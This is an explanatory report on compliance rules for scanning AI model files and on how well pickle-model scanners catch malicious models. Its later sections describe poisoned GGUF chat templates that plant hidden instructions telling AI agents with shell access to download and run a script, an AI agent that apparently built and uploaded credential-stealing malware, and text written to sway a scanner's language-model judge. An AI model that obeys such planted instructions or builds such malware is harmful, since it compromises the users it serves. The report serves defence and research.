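The binding rules mostly concern malware or security testing in general. One example is a contract clause in DFARS, the US Defense Department's supplement to federal procurement rules. The clause, *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), requires many defence contractors to implement another NIST standard, SP 800-171. Requirement 3.14.5 in revision 2 of that standard calls for periodic system scans, and for real-time scans of files from outside sources as users download, open or execute them.

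A model from Hugging Face is a file from an outside source, so the requirement to scan such files applies to it if it enters a covered system. But the requirement doesn't mention model scanners, so ordinary antivirus software could probably satisfy an assessor even if it missed a malicious pickle file.

The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) addresses the hazard more directly. It requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a department-wide AI security policy that covers "model serialization attacks", meaning code hidden in saved model files. This is law, but the duty falls on the department, so a contractor would have to follow the policy only if a contract term required it. The section doesn't prescribe a scanner. The summary in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) leaves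 out serialization attacks, so a compliance team that relied on it would miss the most relevant words.

The U.S. Congress, in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), also ordered a security framework for AI that the department acquires. That section does not itself require scanning either.

The security rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, includes procedures for guarding against, detecting and reporting malicious software. It doesn't specifically mention model files.

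European law is similarly general. Three regulations matter most here:

- **The AI Act.** Article 15 requires suitable cybersecurity for high-risk AI systems, including measures against poisoned training data and tampered pre-trained components where appropriate. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk duties, originally due in August 2026, so a company must check the date for its own system.
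- **The Cyber Resilience Act.** Manufacturers of products with digital elements must check third-party components with due diligence, test their products regularly and keep a software bill of materials. These duties apply from 11 December 2027, but the duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents began on 11 September 2026.
- **The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA).** This law has applied to financial firms since January 2025. Its list of security tests includes vulnerability scans, open-source analyses and, where feasible, source code reviews.

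A company could use a model scan as evidence under any of these laws, but none of them names model scanning as a separate obligation.

### Rules on where a model may go

Outright bans on sending a model to a vendor apply mainly to classified work, where a contractor can't share classified material with a vendor that lacks the necessary clearance and approved systems. For unclassified models, most rules either set conditions on sharing or don't address it.

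| Text | Type and status in late 2026 | Effect on an upload to an outside scanner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US export controls | Law, in force | Forbids the transfer if it needs a licence and the company has none |
| DFARS clause 252.204-7012 | Contract term, in force | Allows covered information in an outside cloud that meets set security conditions |
| HIPAA | Law, in force | Allows a vendor to receive patient information under a suitable agreement |
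| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Law, in force | Allows outside processing on conditions, with more for transfers abroad |
| DORA | Law, in force | Allows outside suppliers, with required contract terms and risk checks |
| SP 800-218A | Voluntary standard | Silent on vendors; the organisation approves environments |
| Eight-agency guidance | Advice | Silent on where to scan; recommends checks on suppliers |
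| Section 1513 | Law that directs the department | Silent; a later contract rule may add limits |
| AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act | Law, applying in stages | No general ban on outside scanning |

Under PS.1.1 of SP 800-218A, an organisation should consider requiring all model development to take place in environments it has approved. PO.5.1 recommends keeping sensitive development data only in approved environments, and in approved locations within them. Neither item necessarily requires the organisation to scan models on its own machines, because it could review a vendor's cloud and approve it.

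PS.1.3 lists several extra protections for model weights, including encryption, digital signatures, approval by more than one person and air-gapped environments. The organisation chooses protections in proportion to the risk, so an air gap is an option for a valuable or dangerous model but would make little sense for an unchanged public one.

The best argument for local scanning in SP 800-218A is a recommendation under PS.1.1 to permit only indirect access to model weights. Uploading the weights to a scanning vendor gives it a complete copy, which is hard to reconcile with that advice. A company that follows the recommendation strictly would scan models within its own environment, but the standard is voluntary.

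### Defence information in a vendor's cloud

DFARS protects "covered defense information", which includes controlled technical information and other unclassified information that law or government policy requires to be safeguarded. This applies whether the Defense Department supplied the information or the contractor developed or used it for the contract. Technical information that is lawfully public is not controlled, so an unchanged public model would normally fall outside this protection.

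The clause covers technical data and software but doesn't mention model weights, so it's unclear whether it applies to a model fine-tuned on controlled engineering drawings. Somebody might be able to extract details of the drawings from the model, so it is prudent to treat the weights as covered until the contracting officer confirms otherwise.

Even then, the contractor may use an outside cloud provider if the provider's security is equivalent to the Moderate baseline of FedRAMP, the US government's programme for authorising cloud services. The provider must also comply with the clause's terms on reporting incidents, handling malware, preserving evidence and giving investigators access.

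The department interpreted "equivalent" strictly in a memo described in Crowell & Moring's *No Longer Cloudy*. A provider needs either FedRAMP authorisation at the Moderate or High level, or an outside assessment confirming that it meets every Moderate control, so a vendor's general security certificate wouldn't be enough.

Changes to FedRAMP in 2026 have complicated this check. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), an industry group, reported concern that the department wouldn't accept the new Class C certification as equivalent to Moderate. A contractor whose scanning vendor has only that certification should ask the contracting officer before uploading a covered model.

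The cloud conditions also apply to a hybrid scan if its results contain covered information, so the contractor needs to check the outgoing report as well as where the scan runs.

DFARS can require a file to leave the organisation. If a contractor isolates malicious software in connection with a reported cyber incident, it must submit that software to the department's Cyber Crime Center, following instructions from the center or the contracting officer. An internal policy that bars model files from leaving should therefore include an exception for this case.

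The department's certification programme, CMMC, checks whether contractors protect information as required. On 13 July 2026, the Department of War (also called the Defense Department) suspended the programme's second phase, which was due to begin in November. According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026), this removed third-party certification requirements for now but left the DFARS clause, cloud duties and self-assessments in force. The suspension therefore did not loosen the limits on sending covered information to a scanning vendor.

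The suspension makes the contractor's own records more important. NCMBC's *CMMC Updates* notes that a signed affirmation of compliance is a representation to the government, so enforcement now depends more on accurate self-assessment. Anyone who signs for a system that processes models should be able to show which cloud services received those models.

### Limits on the scanner's own AI model

Some rules concern where a model came from, and a clean scan can't satisfy them. According to the Congressional Research Service, another section of the FY2026 act, 1532, bans the department from using or acquiring certain AI systems, including DeepSeek's, without a waiver.

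The ban could also affect the choice of scanner. The research scanner DITTO uses a DeepSeek model by default, so the department would presumably need a different language model or a waiver to use DITTO, even if it hosted everything itself.

The law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* describes a new contract clause for civilian agencies to consider. It comes from the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the US government. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and covers language models that process government data under a contract, unless the contractor uses the model only in its internal systems.

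The clause requires contractors to carry out due diligence on subcontractors and report material violations within 72 hours. It counts firms that handle government data in connection with the contract as subcontractors, so a vendor that receives a model containing such data could be one. Contractors must pass the clause on to subcontractors that perform specified AI tasks, including deployment and monitoring, so the parties would need to establish whether scanning is one of those tasks.

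### Section 1513 after the June deadline

Section 1513 could eventually produce binding rules on scanning models or on where they are kept. It expressly covers model weights, source code, training data and the software used to evaluate a system. The framework must address supply-chain risks, tampering and theft, and its strictest protections must resemble those for national security systems.

The department must also amend DFARS, or take similar action, so that contractors implement the framework's practices. Congress told the department to draw on NIST's SP 800 series where feasible, so the voluntary items in SP 800-218A, which is part of that series, could become contract requirements. But the department must also tailor its requirements to the risk and weigh the harm of slowing AI development. A universal air-gap rule would fit poorly with those instructions.

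Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that section 1513 gives no deadline for the framework or its security requirements. The only fixed date was 16 June 2026, when a status update was due to the congressional defence committees. The section doesn't require the department to publish that update, so contractors can't assume they will see it.

Congress wanted the framework to extend existing programmes such as CMMC, but that route has become less certain since the department began reviewing CMMC in July. In October, the review's task force outlined short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Those steps concern CMMC, not the framework under section 1513.

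Section 1512 also required the department to report to Congress by 31 August on gaps in its AI security and commercial tools that could help. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* mentioned that deadline alongside a June executive order that rejected a licensing regime for AI development. The administration evidently wanted stronger security without a large new approval system.

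In October, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reported a proposal for new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. The proposal was only a bill, so it created no duty. Whether a contractor must scan models locally today depends more on the signed contract and its current DFARS clauses than on any of these plans.

### Export controls

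Export controls can prohibit uploading a model to a vendor even when the vendor has excellent security. US rules restrict sending certain technology abroad and can also treat releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. The Export Administration Regulations cover many civilian and dual-use items, while the International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover defence articles and technical data.

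If a company fine-tunes a model on controlled missile designs and the model could reveal them, the company has to consider where the scanning vendor keeps its servers and which of the vendor's employees can open the files. Using a US data centre isn't enough if foreign staff have access. Depending on the technology and the people involved, the company may need a licence or a vendor that can restrict access to authorised staff.

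Both sets of regulations exempt some strongly encrypted transfers and storage. The exemptions are of little help for a cloud scan, because the vendor normally has to decrypt the file to inspect it.

Published technology and software are often outside the civilian export regulations, so an unchanged public model is usually easier to export. A January 2025 rule would have controlled the weights of certain closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Most companies should therefore start by considering what their training data could reveal, while developers of the largest models should also watch for replacement controls.

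### A hospital's fine-tuned model

Suppose a US hospital has fine-tuned a language model to draft discharge summaries, and an outside company offers to scan it. Before uploading the model, the hospital has to determine whether the upload would disclose protected health information. HIPAA doesn't require the hospital to scan locally.

The answer depends partly on the training records. If the hospital properly de-identified them before training, the weights may contain no protected information. If it used identifiable records, the model could have memorised some of them. The Australian Signals Directorate describes attacks that extract training data or reveal whether a particular record was in the training set. HIPAA has no special test for model weights, so a cautious hospital would treat this model as protected unless a qualified expert found that the risk of identifying patients was very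 small.

The files beside the weights may pose a more obvious problem, because a model folder can contain test conversations, logs or a forgotten sample of patient notes. The hospital should remove these before it records the digest and scans the folder, then deploy the cleaned version. If it cleaned only the vendor's copy, it would be deploying files that nobody had scanned.

| What the hospital sends | Likely position under HIPAA |
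| --- | --- |
| The unchanged public base model | No patient information, so no HIPAA barrier to the upload |
| A model trained only on properly de-identified records | Usually allowed, after a check of the other files |
| A model that may contain identifiable records | Treat as protected and sign a business associate agreement first |
| Scan findings only | Treat as protected if they could contain patient details |

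A business associate agreement is the contract HIPAA requires when a vendor handles protected information for a hospital. It limits how the vendor may use the information and requires safeguards, breach reports and similar terms for subcontractors. It also covers returning or destroying the information when the contract ends. A vendor that promises to keep the model encrypted still needs this agreement, because under US health department guidance, a cloud company that stores encrypted patient information is a business associate even if it doesn't have the decryption key.

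Even when an agreement allows the upload, HIPAA generally requires the hospital to make reasonable efforts to disclose only the minimum information needed for a task. If a scanner inside the hospital can do the same job, sending the complete weights is hard to justify. Hybrid scanning would disclose less, though the hospital would still need to check the results for patient details.

SP 800-218A gives the hospital another reason for caution. Under PS.3.2, it recommends tracking models trained on sensitive data, including health information, and deciding whether to restrict them to people who already have access to that data. The vendor's analysts wouldn't normally have that access.

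The hospital could sensibly scan the public base model with the outside service before fine-tuning, then scan the finished model in-house. The vendor would then receive no patient data. HIPAA would allow an outside scan of the finished model under suitable terms, so keeping it inside would be hospital policy.

A hospital in the EU would face different conditions. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. Regulators would consider how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from it. If the model contains such data, the hospital needs to have a lawful basis for processing it, apply the additional protections for health data, and have a contract with the scanning company. If that company is outside the European Economic Area, sending it the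 model would also need to comply with the GDPR's rules on international transfers, for example because the company is in an approved country or the contract includes standard clauses.

### Financial firms and their scanning vendors

Under DORA, the bank could use an outside scanning service, but it would have to manage the vendor as a technology supplier. The contract must specify the countries or regions where the vendor provides the service and processes data, and require the vendor to give notice before changing them. It must also cover data protection and the return of data when the service ends. If the service supports a critical or important function, the bank needs stronger terms, including audit rights and an exit plan.

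DORA also requires the bank to keep a register of its technology suppliers. If a data scientist opens a free scanning account with a work email and the register omits the provider, the bank could have a compliance problem even if the model contains no customer data.

The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act focus more on the security of the finished system or product. A manufacturer can use an outside scanner under either law, but passing a scan doesn't transfer its responsibility to the vendor. A model that contains personal data must still satisfy the GDPR.

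### Does compliance require local scanning?

None of the texts in the table requires every organisation to scan its models locally, but some make local scanning the practical choice in particular cases. For example, a defence contractor may have no suitable FedRAMP vendor, an exporter may be unable to confirm who would handle its files, or a classified network may have no permitted connection to a commercial scanning service.

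Private contracts can be stricter than the law. A customer may lend a company data on condition that neither the data nor any model trained on it goes to a third party. The company must then scan the model on its own systems rather than upload it to an outside scanning service.

In the remaining cases, local scanning is the organisation's own policy. That policy may be well founded, but staff will find it harder to review if it is called a legal requirement. For example, staff who are told that "HIPAA forbids cloud scanning" may not realise that the actual obstacle is the lack of a business associate agreement with the vendor, which they could arrange.

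When a model may not leave the organization, the compliance file should state the exact provision or contract term that applies, the information in the model that triggers it, and the condition the vendor fails to meet. If the reason is internal policy, the file should list the policy's owner and review date. It should also cover outgoing results and telemetry.

### A record that an auditor can check

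An auditor needs to connect the scan to a specific model and decision. A dashboard with a green tick isn't enough, because the model or the scanning rules may have changed since. The hospital could keep a record like this invented one:

```
model         discharge-writer, version 7
digest        SHA-256 of file manifest: 91be04...
scanner       example-scanner 1.4.2
rules         version 212
scan date     18 November 2026, 09:42 UTC
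location      hospital scan server
coverage      14 of 14 files
findings      1 medium: custom Python code
report        report.sarif, SHA-256: 5d20c7...
decision      allowed under exception EX-31
approver      head of clinical software security
exception     this finding and digest only;
              code reviewed; expires 16 February 2027
retention     six years after the model leaves service
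```

The auditor can choose a running model, recalculate its digest and find the matching record. The scan date should come before deployment, and the rule version should be one the hospital had approved at the time. The coverage line shows any files the scanner skipped. The hospital should also sign the record, just as the bank's pipeline signs its verdicts.

The approver should have authority to accept the risk and shouldn't be the person who requested the model. The auditor would expect to see the review behind the exception for the custom Python code. After 16 February, the hospital would need a new decision or evidence that it had removed the model. It should also keep records of blocked models, since approvals alone can't show that the gate works.

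None of these texts sets a single retention period for all model scans. DFARS requires contractors to preserve images of affected systems and relevant monitoring data for at least 90 days after submitting an incident report. CMMC requires contractors to keep assessment evidence for six years, and HIPAA sets the same period for required security documentation. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must keep technical documentation for ten years after placing the system on the market. The Cyber Resilience Act sets at least ten years, or the product's support period if that is longer.

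A scan report may belong to any of these sets of documents, so when the organisation creates the record, it should decide which retention periods apply. If a period is counted only from the scan date, the evidence could be deleted while the model is still running. In the hospital example, the six years therefore start when the model leaves service. The hospital should keep patient details out of the record, because a long retention period would otherwise preserve sensitive data that the audit doesn't need.

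## How often scanners miss attacks and flag harmless models

An auditor can confirm from the hospital's record that a scan took place, but not that the scanner was right. The main factual dispute between people who trust a gate and people who don't is how often scanners are wrong. Researchers assess this with three measures. Scanning coverage is the share of files for which a scanner completes its analysis and returns a verdict. The false positive rate is the share of harmless models that the scanner flags as malicious, and the false negative rate is the share of malicious models that it passes as harmless.

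### Four scanners on 1,051 models

In October 2026 Qin and colleagues published a comparison of their own scanner, DITTO, with three established ones. They ran all four on 959 harmless and 92 malicious pickle models:

| Scanner | How it decides | Scanning coverage | False positive rate | False negative rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModelScan | Denylist | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | Denylist and allowlist | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
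| Fickling | Allowlist | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | A language model assesses how the file uses each import | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

DITTO's figures are averages over three runs, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

On these numbers, none of the three established scanners works well as the only gate. ModelScan missed seven malicious models and couldn't analyse a fifth of the files. PickleScan caught every malicious model it could scan but flagged more than a quarter of the harmless ones.

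The researchers got Fickling's 99.5% using its default allowlist, which permits only a few basic Python types, such as `set` and `bool`. Almost any real model fails because it also imports functions from PyTorch or a similar library. Trail of Bits built a separate allowlist for machine-learning files, which caught all the malicious files and passed 99% of the safe ones in the company's own test. The 99.5% is therefore a fair warning about the default setting, but a poor guide to how Fickling performs with the machine-learning allowlist.

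Trail of Bits' figures are only preliminary evidence, though. The company made its malicious test files by inserting attacks into ordinary ones, and it took both the allowlist and the test files from public Hugging Face repositories. The scanner could be much less accurate on files with less common imports, such as models from small research libraries.

The 1,051 models came from four places:

| Where the files came from | Harmless | Malicious |
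| --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face files with no valid scan result | 685 | 0 |
| Hugging Face files labelled "unsafe" | 21 | 0 |
| The test files for PickleBall, the restricted loader | 253 | 83 |
| Attacks that the DITTO team constructed | 0 | 9 |

The 21 "unsafe" files came from the team's survey of popular repositories. The researchers inspected each by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were fine-tuned YOLO models whose files use `getattr` to rebuild the model. A gate that blocked only files with Hugging Face's most serious label would have stopped 21 harmless models in that survey and no malicious ones. ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling also flagged all 21, so checking with any of them would not have prevented these false alarms.

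### Counting the files that a scanner could not read

The two error rates leave out every file that a scanner failed to analyse. A gate still has to do something with those files, so the raw counts are more informative. They follow from the published percentages:

| Scanner | Malicious: flagged | Malicious: passed | Malicious: no verdict | Harmless: flagged | Harmless: passed | Harmless: no verdict |
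| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModelScan | 76 | 7 | 9 | 37 | 713 | 209 |
| PickleScan | 84 | 0 | 8 | 272 | 677 | 10 |
| Fickling | 82 | 1 | 9 | 951 | 5 | 3 |
| DITTO | 92 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 952 | 0 |

A gate that fails open, admitting any model whose scan fails, would have let in 16 of the 92 malicious models (17%) with ModelScan, about twice that scanner's official false negative rate. With PickleScan, it would have let in eight, despite a false negative rate of zero.

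If the gate fails closed, blocking any model the scanner cannot scan, ModelScan loses most of its apparent advantage in false alarms. A gate using ModelScan would have stopped 246 harmless models (26%), though ModelScan flagged only 37 of them. A gate using PickleScan would have stopped 282 (29%). A buyer who compared only the false positive rates, 4.9% for ModelScan and 28.7% for PickleScan, would expect a much bigger difference.

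Most of the malicious files that received no verdict are among the nine attacks the team built. Seven of the attacks follow an earlier study and use packaging that the libraries can unpack but none of the three established scanners could read. The other two exploit a gap the team found in how scanners identify which function a file imports. ModelScan scanned and passed both, Fickling crashed on both, and PickleScan flagged both because they import an unfamiliar module.

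Excluding those nine, PickleScan caught 82 of 83 malicious models and failed to scan the other one. Its weakness in this test was false alarms.

### How DITTO judges a function by its use

DITTO works out what a file does with each import in four steps:

1. DITTO starts the library's normal loading function, such as PyTorch's `torch.load`, and lets it unpack the file. The scanner therefore reaches the same pickle instructions as the library would.
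2. Before Python can run those instructions, DITTO intercepts them and simulates the pickle machine. It carries out the routine steps that build lists and tensors. When the file tries to import, call or change something outside PyTorch's weights-only allowlist, DITTO doesn't do it. It leaves a placeholder that records the attempted step and the values involved.
3. Starting from the risky steps, it works backwards and keeps every earlier step that supplied one of their values. It discards the rest.
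4. A language model reads what remains. Its instructions are to treat anything beyond loading the model's structure and weights as malicious. It describes how the file uses each risky import, then gives a verdict of "likely benign" or "likely malicious", with reasons.

DITTO also has an allowlist, but uses it only to select which steps the language model will examine. An import that isn't on the list gets a closer look without automatically raising an alarm.

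One of the malicious models in the benchmark produced 258 recorded steps. DITTO kept two of them, the import of `eval` and the call that ran it on a string of code. Those two steps were enough for the right verdict, and a person could check them in a minute. One harmless model used `getattr` to look up fixed settings for its training schedule. Another, a weather model, used `functools.partial`, which fills in some of a function's inputs in advance, to prepare standard layers. All three established scanners flagged both harmless models, while DITTO passed them.

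Discarding the routine steps improved accuracy as well as speed. When the researchers gave the language model the complete record, false alarms rose from 7 to 50 and the analysis failed on eight models. The full records were about nine times as long on average, and most of the extra text was unrelated to security.

The researchers also read all 20 false alarms from the three runs. In 13 cases, the record didn't contain enough information to show that a step was harmless, so the language model raised the alarm as a precaution. In the other seven, its verdict contradicted its written reasons. For one NVIDIA model, it described the steps as standard and reported no malicious behaviour, but returned "likely malicious". A pipeline could catch this second kind of error by checking the verdict against the reasons, although that would probably require another language model.

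### Why one language model missed 24 attacks

The researchers also tried two other language models for DITTO's last step and changed nothing else:

| Language model | False alarms (of 959) | Missed attacks (of 92) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the default | 7 on average | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 3 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0 | 0 |

With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 26% of the malicious models, more than any of the established scanners did. The 24 files it missed were obvious demonstrations of an attack. For example, they ran a system command, but only to print a message. GPT-4.1-nano apparently classified them as safe because they did no damage.

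That is the wrong test for a gate, because a model file has no reason to run system commands. DITTO's instructions to the language model already ruled out everything except loading. GPT-4.1-nano's input included both the evidence and this rule, but the model applied a different test.

A company that adopts this kind of scanner should therefore pin the language model's version and test the model, as it does for the scanner. The provider of a hosted model may change the version without the company noticing.

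An attacker can also write text in the file to try to influence the language model, a weakness that scanners that only compare names don't have. In one preliminary test by Qin and colleagues, DITTO still identified the attack, but they accept that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed.

### How far to trust the benchmark

DITTO's results are impressive, but its designers also built the benchmark. They studied how the other scanners failed on 715 files, designed DITTO to avoid those failures, and then included the same files in the benchmark, where they make up 68% of the total. DITTO ought to do well on files its designers had already studied. The files from the PickleBall study provide better evidence, although DITTO's designers knew that study too.

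The harmless files aren't typical either. Most were included because Hugging Face had no valid scan result for them, so they may be unusual in other ways. The researchers judged them harmless by carefully reading the pickle instructions, but they could still have missed something.

The number of malicious models also limits what a perfect score can show. If a scanner has a true false negative rate of *m*, the chance that it catches every attack in a random sample of 92 is (1 − *m*)^92, or about 5% when *m* = 3.2%. So even with a random sample, zero misses would only suggest that the true rate is below roughly 3%. The 92 models weren't a random sample, and new attacks may differ from all of them.

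A second academic test shows how much the choice of files and settings can matter. Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026), in *SafePickle*, compared several scanners on 648 harmless and 79 malicious files that they had collected from Hugging Face, and again on the PickleBall files. The table sets their results beside DITTO's, with the false positive rate first and the false negative rate second:

| Scanner | DITTO benchmark | SafePickle's own files | PickleBall files, as tested for SafePickle |
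| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModelScan | 4.9% / 8.4% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| PickleScan | 28.7% / 0% | 100% / 2.5% | 7.5% / 2.8% |
| Fickling | 99.5% / 1.2% | 14.3% / 42.9% | 42.9% / 11.8% |
| ClamAV | not tested | 0.2% / 96.2% | 0.9% / 73.2% |

These rates can't all be stable properties of the scanners. ModelScan flagged 5% of harmless files in one study and 100% in the other. PickleScan flagged 100% of harmless files in one collection and 7.5% in another collection from the same study.

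The PickleBall files allow a closer comparison because both teams used largely the same ones. The figures from Qin and colleagues imply that PickleScan flagged about 38% of the harmless models in that group, about five times the rate that Ohayon and colleagues found. The teams ran different versions of PickleScan, and each had to turn the scanner's report into a yes or no. PickleScan grades its findings, so a team that counts "suspicious" imports as alarms will get a far higher rate than one that counts only dangerous imports. Neither rule is wrong, but a company has to know which one its own gate will apply before it can use either number.

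ClamAV's results are more consistent, but poor. The antivirus program caught 3 of the 79 malicious files in SafePickle's collection and about a quarter of those from PickleBall. It was designed to recognise known malware, not to interpret pickle instructions, so these low detection rates are unsurprising. A clean ClamAV result on Hugging Face is therefore very weak evidence that a pickle file is safe.

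Ohayon and colleagues developed a scanner that counts how often each type of instruction appears in a file and has learned from labelled examples which patterns suggest an attack. On their own collection, the best version flagged 3.1% of harmless files and missed 12.5% of malicious ones. These percentages are consistent with a test set of only 16 malicious files, two of which it missed. When they trained it on their collection and tested it on the PickleBall files, it missed 7% of the malicious files and flagged 39% of the harmless ones, about thirteen times the rate on their own collection. A scanner can therefore look accurate on files similar to its training data and raise far more false alarms on others.

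### Static analysis as a certification gate

The studies so far measure scanners one file at a time. In *Detecting AI Pickling*, Nice (2026) asked whether static analysis is dependable enough for a company to certify outside models before they enter its registry. Nice wrote the study for the SANS Technology Institute, a college for security specialists.

Nice built a controlled collection of clean and poisoned files, saved in three common ways. The attacks in the poisoned files used several groups of dangerous pickle instructions. Nice then scanned the files without loading them, using Fickling, ModelScan, PickleScan and Python's `pickletools`.

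Static analysis could detect the inserted attacks in this collection, but some tools flagged too many clean models, and others missed poisoned files saved in certain ways. Nice concluded that a pass-or-fail policy based on a single tool is brittle, especially while attackers keep finding new ways around the tools.

This agrees with the DITTO benchmark, where no established scanner had both few misses and few false alarms. Running two scanners and blocking a model if either flags it helps less than their individual miss rates suggest, because their mistakes aren't independent. Pickle scanners all begin by finding the instructions and checking the names of imports, which is why three of them failed on the same seven attacks. If their mistakes were independent, the false negative rates would multiply, so two scanners that each miss 8% of attacks would together miss 0.64%. Using two scanners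 also adds false alarms, since a harmless model has to pass both.

A second scanner is more useful if it works differently from the first. PickleScan followed by DITTO would be a sensible pair. PickleScan is fast and misses little, and DITTO could then examine only the models that PickleScan flagged or couldn't read. On the benchmark, this pair would have caught all 92 attacks with at most about seven false alarms. It would also send far fewer extracts to an outside language model than running DITTO on every model.

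Attackers can design files to get past even a good pair of scanners. Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026), in *ShadowPickle*, report attacks that evaded ten scanners and four model hubs, including one that got past PyTorch's weights-only mode. The miss rates in the earlier tables mostly come from attacks that weren't tuned against these scanners, so a determined attacker would probably evade them more often than the tables suggest. The weights-only bypass also weakens the case for relying on a restricted loader alone, so a company that loads pickle files from strangers still needs to do so on an isolated machine.

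### Malicious models found in November 2026

Benchmarks test scanners on files that researchers have chosen. Two discoveries in November 2026 revealed what attackers were uploading to Hugging Face, most of which was not in pickle format.

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November found five malicious GGUF models, with 2,428 downloads in total. All five were still online the next day. Düzgün has an interest in these findings, because the article recommends a GGUF checking tool that Düzgün publishes. But it also names the models and describes what was wrong with them, so other researchers can check the findings.

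Two of the models came from an account called Mir2k. Each had a Windows program for controlling a computer remotely hidden after the weights, in a part of the file that the software running the model never reads. The program was inactive at first. On the day of the scan, the account changed the models' chat templates so that every answer would start with a command for the user to run, which would unpack the program and start it.

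The other three came from an account called timdedid and contained no hidden program. Their templates added an instruction, invisible to the user, when the user's message contained a common phrase. The instruction told any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script. The phrase was "What is", according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

Two days before Düzgün's scan, JFrog reported a different campaign. It began with a fake Llama model whose files stole passwords and keys, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). JFrog was highly confident that an AI agent had built and uploaded the model, because the agent tested it on its own machine and accidentally published its own keys. Five hours later, the same account uploaded another model under a new name, with no weights, only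 a configuration file that pointed to malicious Python code. Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

A pickle scanner would have been little help with most of these files:

| Malicious content | What a pickle scanner would do | What would have found it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program attached to a GGUF file | Skip the file, because the format isn't pickle | A check that the file ends where its last tensor ends |
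| Chat template in a GGUF file | Skip the file | A comparison with a reviewed template |
| The fake Llama model | Read its two malicious pickle files, but not its Python code | A pickle scan, or a rule against custom Python code |
| The model with no weights | Find nothing to read | A rule against custom Python code |

DITTO's perfect coverage applies to pickle files, not to these cases. General antivirus software does open GGUF files and might have recognised the program hidden in the first Mir2k model. The attacker compressed the program in the second model, and Düzgün warns that antivirus engines don't detect it in that form.

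Most checks in the last column are the intake rules described earlier for safe formats rather than scans for known attacks. The layout check for safetensors would also work on GGUF files if it allowed for padding after the last tensor.

A scan's result also depends on when it is run. A company that scanned a Mir2k model on 25 November would have seen a harmless template, but would have received the dangerous one if it downloaded the model again two days later. Pinning the download to an exact commit would have kept the new template out, but the company would still have had the hidden program on its disks.

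### What the counts say about prevalence

Five malicious models among 3.27 million is about 1.5 per million. It would be a mistake to conclude that a random download is almost certainly safe, because other searches have produced very different rates. Pradhan and colleagues mention two earlier ones:

| Search | Models examined | Malicious models found | Per million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MalHug | About 760,000 | 91 | About 120 |
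| ModelTracer | 12,793 | 14 | About 1,090 |
| Düzgün, November 2026 | 3,273,389 | 5 | About 1.5 |

The highest rate is more than 700 times the lowest. The three searches looked for different things. MalHug and ModelTracer searched for code that runs while a model loads, and Düzgün's five are all GGUF models with bad templates, hidden programs or both. The searches also took place at different times, but that can't explain most of the gap. Each count is a minimum for the kind of attack the search could detect.

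A count on a single day also misses models the site has already removed. The repositories in JFrog's report were gone by the time Düzgün's scan began, so they aren't among the five. Attackers may upload many models that last only a few hours, and a single-day count would find few of them.

Counting repositories can overstate the number of malicious models. In the case that JFrog reported, Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories. Judging by their names, two held the models meant for victims, nine were tests of a tokenizer loader and two were for storing stolen data. The repository count is therefore more than six times the model count.

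Hugging Face's download counts are also hard to interpret, because one person or automated pipeline can download a model many times. The two Mir2k models had 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads, but anyone who downloaded them before 26 November got a harmless template. After that date, the user still had to copy the command and run it. The number of infected computers is therefore probably much smaller than the "2400+ victims" in the article's title, but nobody has measured it.

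A few popular fake repositories can also draw more downloads than all other malicious ones combined. According to the figure in HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), the fake Privacy Filter had over 80 times as many downloads as Düzgün's five models together. A company's chance of encountering malware depends less on the share of malicious repositories than on whether its staff choose well-known publishers or whatever is trending.

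The two discoveries in November are too few to establish a move away from pickle, and the fake Llama model still contained pickle attacks alongside its Python code. Ohayon and colleagues cite a 2024 JFrog figure that 95% of the malicious models seen on Hugging Face were PyTorch files. Attackers do have good reason to try other routes now that safetensors is the default and PyTorch restricts what pickle files can do.

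### What an alarm means when attacks are rare

Whatever the true rate, malicious models are a tiny minority, and this changes the meaning of a scanner's alarm. If *p* is the share of models that are malicious, *f* the false positive rate and *m* the false negative rate, then the share of alarms that are genuine is:

*p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

At MalHug's rate of 120 malicious files per million, about 12 in 100,000 files would be malicious. At its benchmark rates, DITTO would flag those 12 and about 700 harmless files, so only one alarm in 59 would be genuine. PickleScan's rates would produce about 28,700 false alarms, and roughly one alarm in 2,400 would be genuine. At ModelTracer's higher rate of malicious files, about one DITTO alarm in seven would be genuine.

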